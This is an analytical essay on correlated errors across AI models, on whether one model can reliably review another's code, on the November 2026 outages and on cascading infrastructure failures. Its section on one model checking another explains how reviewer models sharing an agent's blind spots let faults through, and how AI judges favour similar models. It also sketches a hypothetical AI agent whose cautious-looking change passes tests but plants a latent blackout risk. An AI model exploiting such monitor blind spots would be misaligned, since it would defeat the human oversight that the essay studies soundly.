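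In an invented example, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire from the same three candidates, one of whom is much better than the others. A screening tool ranks the best candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. Each firm's own manager ranks that candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%, so the tool is more accurate. If both firms rely on their managers, each has a 41.25% chance of hiring the best candidate. A firm that switches to the tool raises its own chance to 47.5% and leaves its rival with 38%, so the rival switches too. Each then has a 40% chance, slightly lower than when both relied on their managers. When the tool ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss that person, whereas a second manager might have disagreed with the first.

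The loss here is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that, in its model of a hiring market, monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But the example explains why firms might give up independent judgement without anyone acting foolishly. They could keep some of it by using different AI models, if those models make different mistakes.

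### How similar the mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a harder set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, 349 models agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

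In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Without this adjustment, accurate models look more alike than they are. For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band.

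Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) pose the main challenge to these results in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Two independent models will both tend to fail on hard questions, which can make their errors look related. When they allowed for difficulty, the apparent similarity shrank a great deal, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that all the models miss because of a shared blind spot will look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, for example, the errors seemed almost unrelated, and the similarity appeared only when they added models from other companies for comparison.

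The cause makes no immediate difference to a company that relies on a second model, since the fault gets through either way. Knight and Leveson made the same point about their programs. But the cause does affect the remedy. If the task itself is hard, swapping one model for another won't help much, though a clearer specification might.

Tests of more recent models also find shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Across the six frontier models in the study, the correlation on these questions was almost unchanged after adjusting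 for difficulty, as measured by a group of weaker models.

If two judges have the same error rate *p* and an error correlation *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). For an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, that is about 4.8%, so when one judge is wrong, the other is wrong about 60% of the time. The weaker models in the same study were wrong 34% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20, which implies that two of them were both wrong on about 16% of pairs. Similarity therefore seems to rise with capability, which makes a second opinion from a similar model less useful, but shared errors still become rarer because errors of every kind do.

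Larger groups of models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item in total. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

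Most of these tests offered a fixed set of answers, which may understate how often models make the same mistakes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed the same 17. In a smaller test, 18 models all failed the same five of 63 coding problems. Chen also asked 79 science questions in two formats. At least one model got each question right when it was multiple choice, but all the models got the same ten wrong when they had to write their own answers. These counts are small, and companies have since released stronger models. But coding agents usually have to write their own answers, so the second format is closer to their work.

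### One model checking another

Suppose 2% of an AI agent's changes are faulty and a second model reviews every change. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the agent's and it misses 10% of the faults, two faulty changes in every 1,000 get through. If the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the agent and misses 60%, 12 get through.

Adding more reviewers may still leave many faults unnoticed. In the table below, the similar reviewers all miss the same half of the faults, and each independently misses a fifth of the rest.

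| Number of reviewers | Faults that get through per 1,000 changes, independent reviewers | Faults that get through per 1,000 changes, similar reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| One | 2 | 12 |
| Two | 0.2 | 10.4 |
| Three | 0.02 | 10.1 |

The numbers are invented, although 60% is close to how often one of Hossain and colleagues' three judges was wrong when another was. A company could easily mistake the similar reviewer for an independent one. If it tests the reviewer on faults that people wrote, the reviewer might catch 90% of them and still miss most of the agent's, so the test needs to use faults that the agent has produced.

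AI judges are also too generous to models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's.

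A reviewer from another company is only somewhat better. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that the best single review came from a top-tier model other than the one that did the work, though its lead over the best form of same-model review was not statistically significant. Lightweight models, which companies might choose to save money, had no advantage over having the original model review its own work.

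Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, help explain why the gain from combining different models can be small. They had pairs of open models judge true and false statements, and used simple detectors to read the judgements from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of detector, that share rose slightly. Accuracy mattered more than family, because models that are often wrong will often be wrong together by chance.

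That conclusion may not carry over to stronger models, because the correlation between errors matters more as errors become rarer. If two judges each have an error rate of 8% and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, only about an eighth of their joint errors would be expected by chance.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that takes little work and needs no answer key. If a model accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, it must be wrong about one. If two models both accept both statements, they share an error. But a model that is consistently wrong would pass this check, as would a reviewer that consistently judged two seconds to be a sensible timeout.

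### Choosing models for their differences

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to choose models that would make different mistakes. They measured how much 38 models' written responses differed in structure, then formed groups of five from the most varied models. When answering by majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The improvement is modest, and they did not test agents.

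Variety can also reduce accuracy, because the models that differ most from the best ones are often worse. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker models to six frontier ones doubled the independent evidence, from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. But the three best frontier judges voting alone were slightly more accurate, at 93.3% against 91.5%. In Chen's harder test, a majority vote among three models was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the best of the three.

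Voting is a poor rule for reviewing code, though, because one reviewer's alarm is enough to flag a fault. Suppose a weaker but different model catches 30% of the 12 faults that the similar reviewer missed. If any reviewer can stop a change, the number of faults that get through falls to 8.4 on average. But if the weaker model also objects to 10% of the sound changes, it raises 98 false alarms for the three or four extra faults it catches, and people would probably start to ignore it.

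A different kind of check, such as replaying a sale day's traffic, may add more independence than another model would, because its result doesn't depend on what any model learned in training.

### The case for sharing

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against relying on the analogy often drawn between monoculture in software and a farm that plants one crop and loses everything to one disease. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper that formalized the problem, but he and Hedden doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people are shut out of every opportunity.

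Kim and colleagues' simulated job market gives both sides some support. When 20 firms each picked an AI model at random to screen applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had independently interviewed a random quarter of applicants, only about 0.3% would have got none (0.75²⁰). But when firms competed for a limited number of workers, the applicants who were hired did best if all the firms used the same model, because they had more offers to choose from. Firms did best with the newest models, whose accuracy outweighed the harm from their similarity to one another.

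The strongest argument for sharing software is that people need to find a shared mistake only once. If fifty firms use one payments library, the first to discover a bad timeout can warn the other 49, and one repair fixes it for all of them. If each firm has its own code with its own mistake, the firms have to find and fix fifty mistakes separately. Fifty firms also test a library far more thoroughly than one can. If each has processed a million payments without a failure, their combined record rules out failure rates above about three in 50 million, instead of three in a million.

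This works best when the firms face trouble at different times, so that one can warn the rest. It works badly for the shortened timeout, because their busiest day is the same. Keeping a second library would help in that case, but each library needs its own updates and has its own security flaws, and staff would have less time to understand each one.

### From shared mistakes to simultaneous failures

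None of these experiments measured deployed systems failing at the same time. A benchmark gives every model the same question, but organisations ask for different things and use the results in different settings. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) points out that research on monoculture has studied static, one-shot decisions. A shared wrong answer would become a simultaneous failure only if many organisations put it into use and then encountered the same trigger at about the same time.

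Benchmarks can also understate the risk, because systems that make different mistakes can still fail together. If one model chose a timeout of 1.5 seconds and another chose 2.5, Kim and colleagues' measure would count the two answers as a disagreement. On the day of the sale, a new request had to wait three seconds, so both timeouts would have caused retries.

Choosing a timeout partly requires estimation, and models may err in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found that they tended to guess too high or too low on the same questions. The correlation between their average errors was about 0.65 after the effect of extreme values was limited.

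*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that, in real code, AI assistants appear to be standardizing programmers' style and default settings, while their overall approaches to problems remain varied. For example, 42 has spread as the seed, or starting value, for random numbers. Sharing a seed is usually harmless, but programmers might also accept a default timeout without much thought.

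Ron and colleagues' method could test this more directly. They note that their results may not apply to long-running services, and a payments library is part of such a service. Researchers could have agents from different companies each write a payments library, run every version against the same simulated sale, and count how many jam.

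## What the outages of November 2026 show

Between 12 and 18 November 2026, several large systems failed. Microsoft's email service was down for nearly a day, and the US government stopped every airline departure in the country for more than four hours. Customers of several large banks had trouble reaching their money, the National Security Agency (NSA) lost a classified network, and Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay had an outage. Many people feared a coordinated attack. Microsoft has published the most detailed explanation, and its outage closely resembles the payments case.

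### Microsoft 365

The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November to 16:10 UTC the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a consultancy's summary of Microsoft's final report. Exchange Online, the email service, was affected most, but the disruption also affected Teams, SharePoint and many other services. It reached 74 countries, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*.

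In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) blames a latent defect in a Windows configuration that Exchange Online used. Gateway servers pass users' requests to the service, and the defect made them stop responding under heavy load. Three conditions coincided to trigger it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would have been harmless without the defect.

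Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), citing Microsoft's preliminary report, traces the defect to a July update meant to fix an earlier problem. Microsoft released the update gradually over several weeks without seeing any trouble, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months. Load tests had missed the defect because Microsoft ran them only on older, weaker machines. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* adds that the newer servers were more vulnerable than the ones in the test labs. The preliminary report also said that nearly 14% of gateway capacity was out of service, but attributed this to an unrelated issue from the day before rather than planned maintenance.

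An invented example shows how three harmless conditions can add up. Suppose each server runs at 60% of its capacity at the daily peak and 45% at other times, the Teams traffic adds a fifth to the load, and 14% of the servers are unavailable. A defect stalls any server that goes above 80%. With any two of the three conditions, the load is at most 72%. With all three, it reaches 84% and the servers stall, though servers without the defect could handle that load.

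Once servers began to stall, Microsoft's traffic management sent their users to healthy servers, which made those more likely to stall too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding. If every user had kept trying to connect, each remaining server would have received at least five times its usual share of traffic. Barriers between regions should have contained the failure, but a separate fault let it through.

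Engineers took about three hours to work out that the load on each server was high because other servers were missing, not because total traffic had grown. The servers they brought back failed again soon after traffic returned. Like the retry storm, this failure kept itself going after it started.

Teams could switch between two independent gateway systems, whose different designs protected against a shared fault. When Teams had trouble about 15 hours before the main outage, it switched to the system that Exchange Online relied on, which added to that system's load. A backup that serves two sets of users needs enough capacity for both.

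Isolated servers in some regions had also started to fail after the Teams traffic moved, which was a warning before engineers received the high-priority alert about Exchange Online. Even without this warning, three months of success would have been weak evidence against such a fault.

### The US ground stop

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres from which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls high-altitude traffic. Departures did not resume until 8:15 p.m., making this the longest national ground stop since the attacks of September 2001 (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, but the FAA said the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely (Scribner, 2026, *What we know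 about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*).

About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds overwhelmed ageing equipment in the FAA's network, which carries radar data and radio calls. That is only 200 to 250 attempts a second, so the equipment seems to have had little spare capacity. Investigators traced the attempts to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites.

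The parties disagree about why the router caused a flood. On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and said a recent move from copper wire to fibre had made it worse. The router's maker had earlier said that the device "functioned as it was configured by the installer". Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026) reports that on 1 December the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that the cause was a new router on a flawed fibre line. He called it a "bad installation", according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). Chappell's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) adds that the contractor had been trying to solve a network problem at the time.

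The FAA has confirmed that the new router set off the flood, but it stresses the installation and the line rather than incompatible equipment. Both explanations could be right, because two routers that work badly together might do no harm until a faulty line interrupts their connection. L3Harris also has a reason to prefer its own version. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department has asked its inspector general to investigate the company.

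The aftermath gives some support to the view that societies repair faults in time. After this one failure, the FAA went through more than 60 similar routers, switching off the function that had caused the flood, and stopped installing new ones. But trouble with one router could still spread across the country 17 years after a router caused an earlier FAA outage. That outage, in 2009, delayed 820 flights and began when a technician from Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris, set up the router wrongly.

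### The NSA and the banks

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say*, first reported the NSA failure on 17 November, with a possible link to a series of software upgrades. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and several other sources then traced the outage to the patching of flaws in PHP, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The network appeared to be working again by 20 November, people familiar with it told DiMolfetta (2026), in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*. The PHP flaws were presumably the PHP2Shell flaws, which researchers had found with AI. If so, the agency was still dealing with them nearly four weeks after the fixes came out.

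The evidence about the banks is weaker. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages that week. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had overwhelmed their systems. The Sun relied on three unnamed people who knew about the talks. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, separately linked badly installed patches to the NSA and bank outages. This may not be independent confirmation, because Warner's office could have heard it from the same executives. A technical report from one of the banks would be much better evidence.

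At a House hearing on 18 November, homeland security secretary Markwayne Mullin, FBI deputy director Christopher Raia and Clayton said there was no evidence of an attack. They tied the disruptions to routine maintenance and patching, according to *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Clayton called the outages "unrelated" to one another. Representative James Walkinshaw replied that they were "not coincidences", because everyone was "frantically patching systems", according to *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026).

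Clayton and Walkinshaw may disagree less than they seem to, because the same conditions can make two failures more likely even if neither caused the other. No known fault links Microsoft's gateways to a router in Arkansas, so in that sense the two outages were unrelated. But Clayton said at the hearing that the rate of patching and upgrading was increasing, and pressure to patch quickly could have made several of the week's other failures more likely.

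How surprising the cluster was depends on how common such outages are. Stanciuc lists five within seven days, counting the banks as one. If outages of that size happen at random about once a month, a calendar week with at least five would occur about once in 4,000 years. If they happen about once a week, it would occur about once in five years. Counting any seven consecutive days, rather than only calendar weeks, would make such clusters more frequent in both cases. National ground stops are very rare, but problems with bank websites are not. Reporters are also more likely to include smaller outages once they have started a list.

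### Three possible roles for AI

AI could have contributed to an outage by writing the faulty code or by finding flaws faster than people could test the fixes, or it could have played no part.

| Outage | Did AI write the faulty code? | Did AI find flaws faster than people could test fixes? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Unknown | No evidence. The July update fixed an earlier problem, but nothing links that problem to AI |
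| Ground stop | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| NSA network | No sign of it | Probably. Clayton blamed patching, and researchers had used AI to find serious PHP flaws |
| Banks | No sign of it | Possibly, according to unnamed sources and a senator's spokesperson |

The ground stop is the clearest case of an outage in which AI played no part. Every account of it involves ageing equipment, a new router and human decisions about when and how to install the router.

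The Microsoft 365 defect and its three triggers are well described, but the descriptions don't establish whether a person or an AI wrote the July change. Even proof that AI wrote it wouldn't show that AI had made outages more likely. If AI writes half of a company's changes and introduces faults at the same rate as the staff, about half of the company's outages will come from AI-written changes. Evidence that AI had made outages more likely would have to show that its share of the faults behind them was larger than its share of the code.

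The best-supported role for AI that week is finding flaws quickly, whereas the accumulation argument is about AI failures that build up unnoticed. People were removing old faults, most of them probably made by humans, and removing them caused trouble. The number of fixes has certainly grown. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America disclosed that it had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

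Suppose each fix has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage. An organisation that installs 170 fixes a month has a 1.7% chance of such an outage each month, and one that installs 1,400 has a 13% chance. If rushed staff test less carefully and the risk of each fix doubles, the second organisation's chance rises to 24%. No organisation needs all of Microsoft's fixes, but most also install fixes from many other suppliers.

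Some of the executives who explained the outages this way run companies that sell security or AI products, so they have a commercial interest in that explanation. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance made the same point, telling Forlini that the number of fixes puts pressure on staff, who don't always have time to test every update fully. Incomplete testing leaves work unreviewed, though AI may play no part in it.

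### CrowdStrike and Amazon Web Services

Latent faults had caused large outages before November 2026. In July 2024, a faulty file from CrowdStrike set off an outage that the company's root-cause analysis traced to software released that February. One part of the program expected 21 inputs, but another supplied only 20. For months nothing used the missing input, so neither the tests nor the first few files exposed the mismatch. The July file did use the missing input, and the program tried to read memory it should not have touched.

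Amazon Web Services (AWS) also blamed a latent defect for its outage of October 2025. Two copies of an automated program kept the internet addresses of a widely used database service up to date. One copy ran unusually slowly and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old set during routine cleanup, which left the service with no addresses. AWS restored them in under three hours, but the system that manages its servers had by then built up such a backlog that it could make no progress until engineers restarted parts of it and limited new requests.

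| Outage | Cause | Reach | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Mismatch in months-old code, exposed by a new file | About 8.5 million computers worldwide | File withdrawn in 78 minutes; 97% of computers working after about six days |
| AWS, October 2025 | Rare timing error between two copies of one program | One group of data centres in Virginia, and services around the world that relied on it | More than 14 hours |
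| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Months-old defect, exposed by load | Users in 74 countries | Nearly 24 hours |
| Ground stop, November 2026 | New router on a flawed line | 17 of 22 US control centres | Under five hours, then days of disrupted schedules |
| NSA, November 2026 | Patching of PHP flaws | One classified network | About three days after the first news report |

Neither reach nor recovery time has clearly grown across the outages on this short list. CrowdStrike's outage still took the longest to recover from. The Microsoft outage lasted longer than the AWS outage, but two cases are too few to establish a trend.

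The comparison weakens any claim that AI is needed to explain November's outages. CrowdStrike released its mismatched code in early 2024, when autonomous coding agents were barely in use, and AWS attributes its outage to a timing error of a long-familiar kind. Engineers were already building systems in which a small fault could lie dormant for months and then stop services around the world. If AI adds many more changes to such systems, repair may not keep up, but the November outages do not show that this has happened.

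### A preview or a temporary peak

*'What the hell is going on?'* (Geller, 2026) presents the outages as a preview of a messier future, in which AI keeps finding serious flaws and organisations struggle to upgrade ageing systems that were not designed for that pace. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House intelligence committee, told Starks that faster patching could cause more frequent outages, but he still considers it vital.

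Steinhauer hopes instead for a "bell curve", in which fixes rise to a peak and then fall as organisations clear the old flaws from their software. He compares the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but much better than letting it collapse.

The number of fixes may or may not fall, depending on how many new flaws appear. Suppose a company's software contains 10,000 security flaws, and its staff, with AI's help, find and fix 10% of those present each month.

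| New flaws each month | Fixes in the first month | Fixes a month after one year | Fixes a month in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | about 280 | 0 |
| 300 | 1,000 | about 500 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Only the first two cases have a peak. Liu and colleagues found that AI tools added more security issues than they fixed, which is a reason to doubt that the number of fixes will fall much. Better models or machine-checked proofs could change that.

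A peak in security patching would also leave many faults unfixed. Microsoft's defect affected how servers behaved under load, and the trouble in Arkansas came from installing equipment. A search for security vulnerabilities would probably find neither. The bell curve could therefore be a poor prediction of outages in general, even if it is a fair one for outages caused by patches.

### What several years of data could settle

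Counting outages alone could not separate these readings, because both predict more outages while the patching continues. If November was part of a temporary peak, outages should become rarer as the number of fixes falls, with the risk from each fix roughly unchanged. If faults are accumulating, outages should keep rising after the patching slows, or each change should become riskier. Researchers would therefore need to count changes as well as failures.

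They would also need the age of each fault that caused an outage. Old faults should cause most outages at first under either reading. If AI-written work is adding many new faults, the share of outages caused by recent code should rise over a few years, and AI should account for a larger share of the faults than of the code. Recovery times would also help, since a system that is losing resilience should take longer to recover from failures of similar size.

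Large outages are so rare that detecting an increase in their rate would take years. Suppose a country normally has 12 a year. A single year with 18 could easily be chance. Even three years at 12 followed by three at 18, a total of 36 compared with 54, would fall just short of the usual 95% standard for statistical significance. Four years at each rate would meet it.

Researchers could get an answer much sooner by counting near misses. If near misses are ten times as common as major outages and rise by the same proportion, comparing 40 in one four-month period with 60 in another would be as informative as almost seven years of data on major outages. The isolated server failures before the Microsoft outage are examples of events to record. Researchers would need fixed rules about what to include, because people look harder for trouble after a famous failure.

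The public record of the November 2026 outages is patchy so far. Microsoft published its preliminary report in a section of its website that only account administrators can open. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, posted a shorter version on X. Outsiders know what happened at the banks mainly from private conversations, and the NSA's network is classified. Aviation investigators, by contrast, publish their findings so that other airlines can learn from them.

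### Staged releases, advance notice and other remedies

In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small group first and to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. A staged release would very probably have kept the CrowdStrike outage minor, because the faulty file crashed computers almost at once. CrowdStrike began staging such files after the outage.

Microsoft's July update was already a staged release, but no stage revealed the fault. If a trigger occurs on one day in 100, a week-long stage has only about a 7% chance of including it. Staging can also hide a fault whose effects depend on how many machines have it. When only a few servers have the defect and stall, the others can easily take their traffic, so the failure stays small. Users lose that protection once every server has the update.

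A company could keep some of this protection by leaving a fifth of its servers on the previous version for several months. Those servers would need enough spare capacity to help in an emergency. Urgent security fixes would still have to go to every server at once, because any server without them would be open to attack.

Tests under realistic conditions would have addressed the Microsoft fault more directly. The company needed to remove some capacity and run heavy loads on the newer servers its customers were using. 365Fanatic notes that Microsoft's next steps run into 2027 and that some have no date yet.

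Advance notice of major upgrades would help organisations avoid making risky changes at the same time. A bank that knew its network supplier planned an upgrade on Friday could postpone its own and have extra staff ready. Microsoft's outage suggests that teams within one company need such warnings too, because maintenance on the gateways overlapped with the arrival of the Teams traffic. A simple rule could stop planned maintenance whenever a backup is in use. But attackers may learn from a notice about a security fix that a flaw exists, or when a system will be unsettled. Officials at the November hearing said they had seen no sign of attackers exploiting the time that patching took. That is reassuring, but it covers only that week and doesn't justify publishing every schedule.

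Most of the proposals for air traffic concern monitoring and money. Scripps News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026) reports that Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, blamed L3Harris for finding the problem too slowly and told Congress on 2 December that his department must watch its contractors more closely. L3Harris has promised better monitoring and asked the router's maker for a software change. Members of Congress from both parties have also pressed for more staff at the federal cybersecurity agency, which has lost people and funding. Mullin replied that new technology lets the agency do its job with fewer people.

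Bedford supports a $50 billion overhaul of air traffic control, although the FAA has not yet spent the $12.5 billion that Congress approved last year, according to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026). The old equipment needs replacing because it could not handle a few hundred messages a second. But the network failed while L3Harris was replacing old equipment, and after thousands of sites the company had finished only a little over 70% of the planned move from copper to fibre. Each remaining installation could disrupt other sites if they all connect to the same network without better barriers between them.

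## Could a large failure become irreversible?

The outages of November 2026 ended within hours or days because the systems that repairers needed still worked. A failure could become irreversible only if it spread to those systems and something stopped people from restarting them. Much of the best evidence about both conditions comes from power grids. Operators have recorded grid failures for decades, and almost everything else in a modern society needs electricity.

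### How far a failure spreads

Suppose each failure in a system directly causes R others on average. One initial failure then leads to R more, those lead to R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is 1/(1 − R). That is 2 failures when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If R is 1 or more, the expected total has no finite limit, and a cascade may continue until nothing is left to break, though it may also stop early by chance. For example, if R is 1.1 and the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, a single failure has about an 18% chance of starting a cascade that doesn't die out.

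Mathematicians call this a branching process. It leaves out the physics of a grid, but *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) points out that engineers can estimate its parameters from fairly little data.

In the table below, new faults and shrinking spare capacity raise R by 0.01 a month. The numbers are invented.

| Month | R | Average failures per incident |
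|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 49 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 50 | 1.00 | No finite limit |

For the first two years, anyone tracking the size of incidents would see a modest increase that could easily be chance, because most of the growth comes in the last few months. Someone who recorded which failures caused which could estimate R, and would have a much better chance of seeing its steady rise.

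Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, made such an estimate from 14 years of records at a large North American utility. They treated power line outages less than an hour apart as one cascade, and found that 84% of the 6,687 cascades stopped at the first step. On average, each outage led to 0.28 others, far below 1. The figure was 0.13 in cascades without bad weather and 0.55 in those with it. However, they caution that a storm can bring down several lines independently, and their method counts those outages as a cascade.

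A low R is also weak reassurance about large cascades, because it is an average measured mostly on small incidents. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, found in the same records that the further a cascade has gone, the more likely it is to continue. If the chance of continuing were 16% at every step, about one cascade in 15 million would reach ten steps. The distribution that fits the data implies about one in 200. The chance of reaching ten steps is 3.7% during storms and 0.4% at other times.

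### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need communications for their controls, and communications need power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models two such networks, in which each node depends on exactly one node in the other network. The researchers remove some nodes at random, along with their partners. Any node that loses its connection to the largest surviving cluster then fails. This disables its partner and may cut off more nodes, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

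A single random network needs an average of one link per node to hold together, but two interdependent ones need about 2.45. With four links per node, a single network keeps a connected core until it has lost 75% of its nodes, whereas the interdependent pair collapses at about 39%. The pair also collapses abruptly, with about 31% of the nodes still working just before the threshold and almost none just after it.

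Buldyrev and colleagues' model omits most of what keeps real infrastructure running. No node has a battery or a second supplier, nobody repairs anything, and the links between the networks only pass on failures. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) used more realistic physics in a model of the Polish grid, which has about 2.4 links per node. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, two random networks that sparse would collapse even without an initial failure.

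Korkali and colleagues disabled 5% of the nodes and varied how many of the rest were connected to a communications network. More connections made the grid safer, even when a local loss of power could disable the communications equipment, because controllers could see overloaded lines and reduce the load before the lines failed. More connections did harm only in an extreme version, in which generators and customers lost power the moment their communications failed. The researchers consider that version unrealistic because it departs from industry design standards.

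A latent fault could make a large failure more plausible. Suppose an AI agent changes the control software for generators so that a generator shuts down when it loses contact with the control centre, instead of continuing to follow its last instruction. The change looks cautious and passes its tests. If many power stations install it, a communications failure that used to be a nuisance would cause a blackout.

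A map of the grid's connections is, by itself, a poor guide to where such a blackout would spread. When a line fails, its power moves to other routes, so the next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid. A measure based only on connections had a correlation of 0.48 with the size of the simulated blackouts, and 0.21 when the initial failures were random.

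### The sizes of blackouts

Very large blackouts are more common than a bell curve would suggest. Their sizes roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of a blackout affecting more than *x* customers is proportional to *x*^−α. Some researchers attribute this to self-organized criticality, in which growing demand pushes a grid towards its limits and upgrades relieve the strain only after failures. If they are right, grids normally operate near a tipping point.

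*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) gives a less alarming explanation, that blackout sizes follow a power law because city sizes do. When a grid breaks into separate pieces, the shortage in a piece depends mainly on its largest city. With the exponent the paper uses for city sizes, α = 1.37, a blackout ten times as large is about 23 times rarer. If this is right, occasional huge blackouts don't show that a grid is close to collapse.

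Models also differ in how often they produce medium-sized blackouts. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, compare models in which blackout sizes follow a power law with models in which a cascade either stops early or takes down a large part of the grid. They find that the pattern depends on details such as how much overload a line tolerates. If cascades are either small or very large, operators will have few medium-sized failures to learn from.

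How long a blackout lasts matters more for recovery than how many people it affects. Nesti and colleagues cite evidence that very long blackouts are much rarer than very large ones. However, *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) describes a study of restoration times at one US operator in which long delays were also more common than a bell curve would suggest. Both findings could be right if the studies measured different things, since a damaged line can stay out of service for weeks while customers get power by another route.

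### Warning signs before a tipping point

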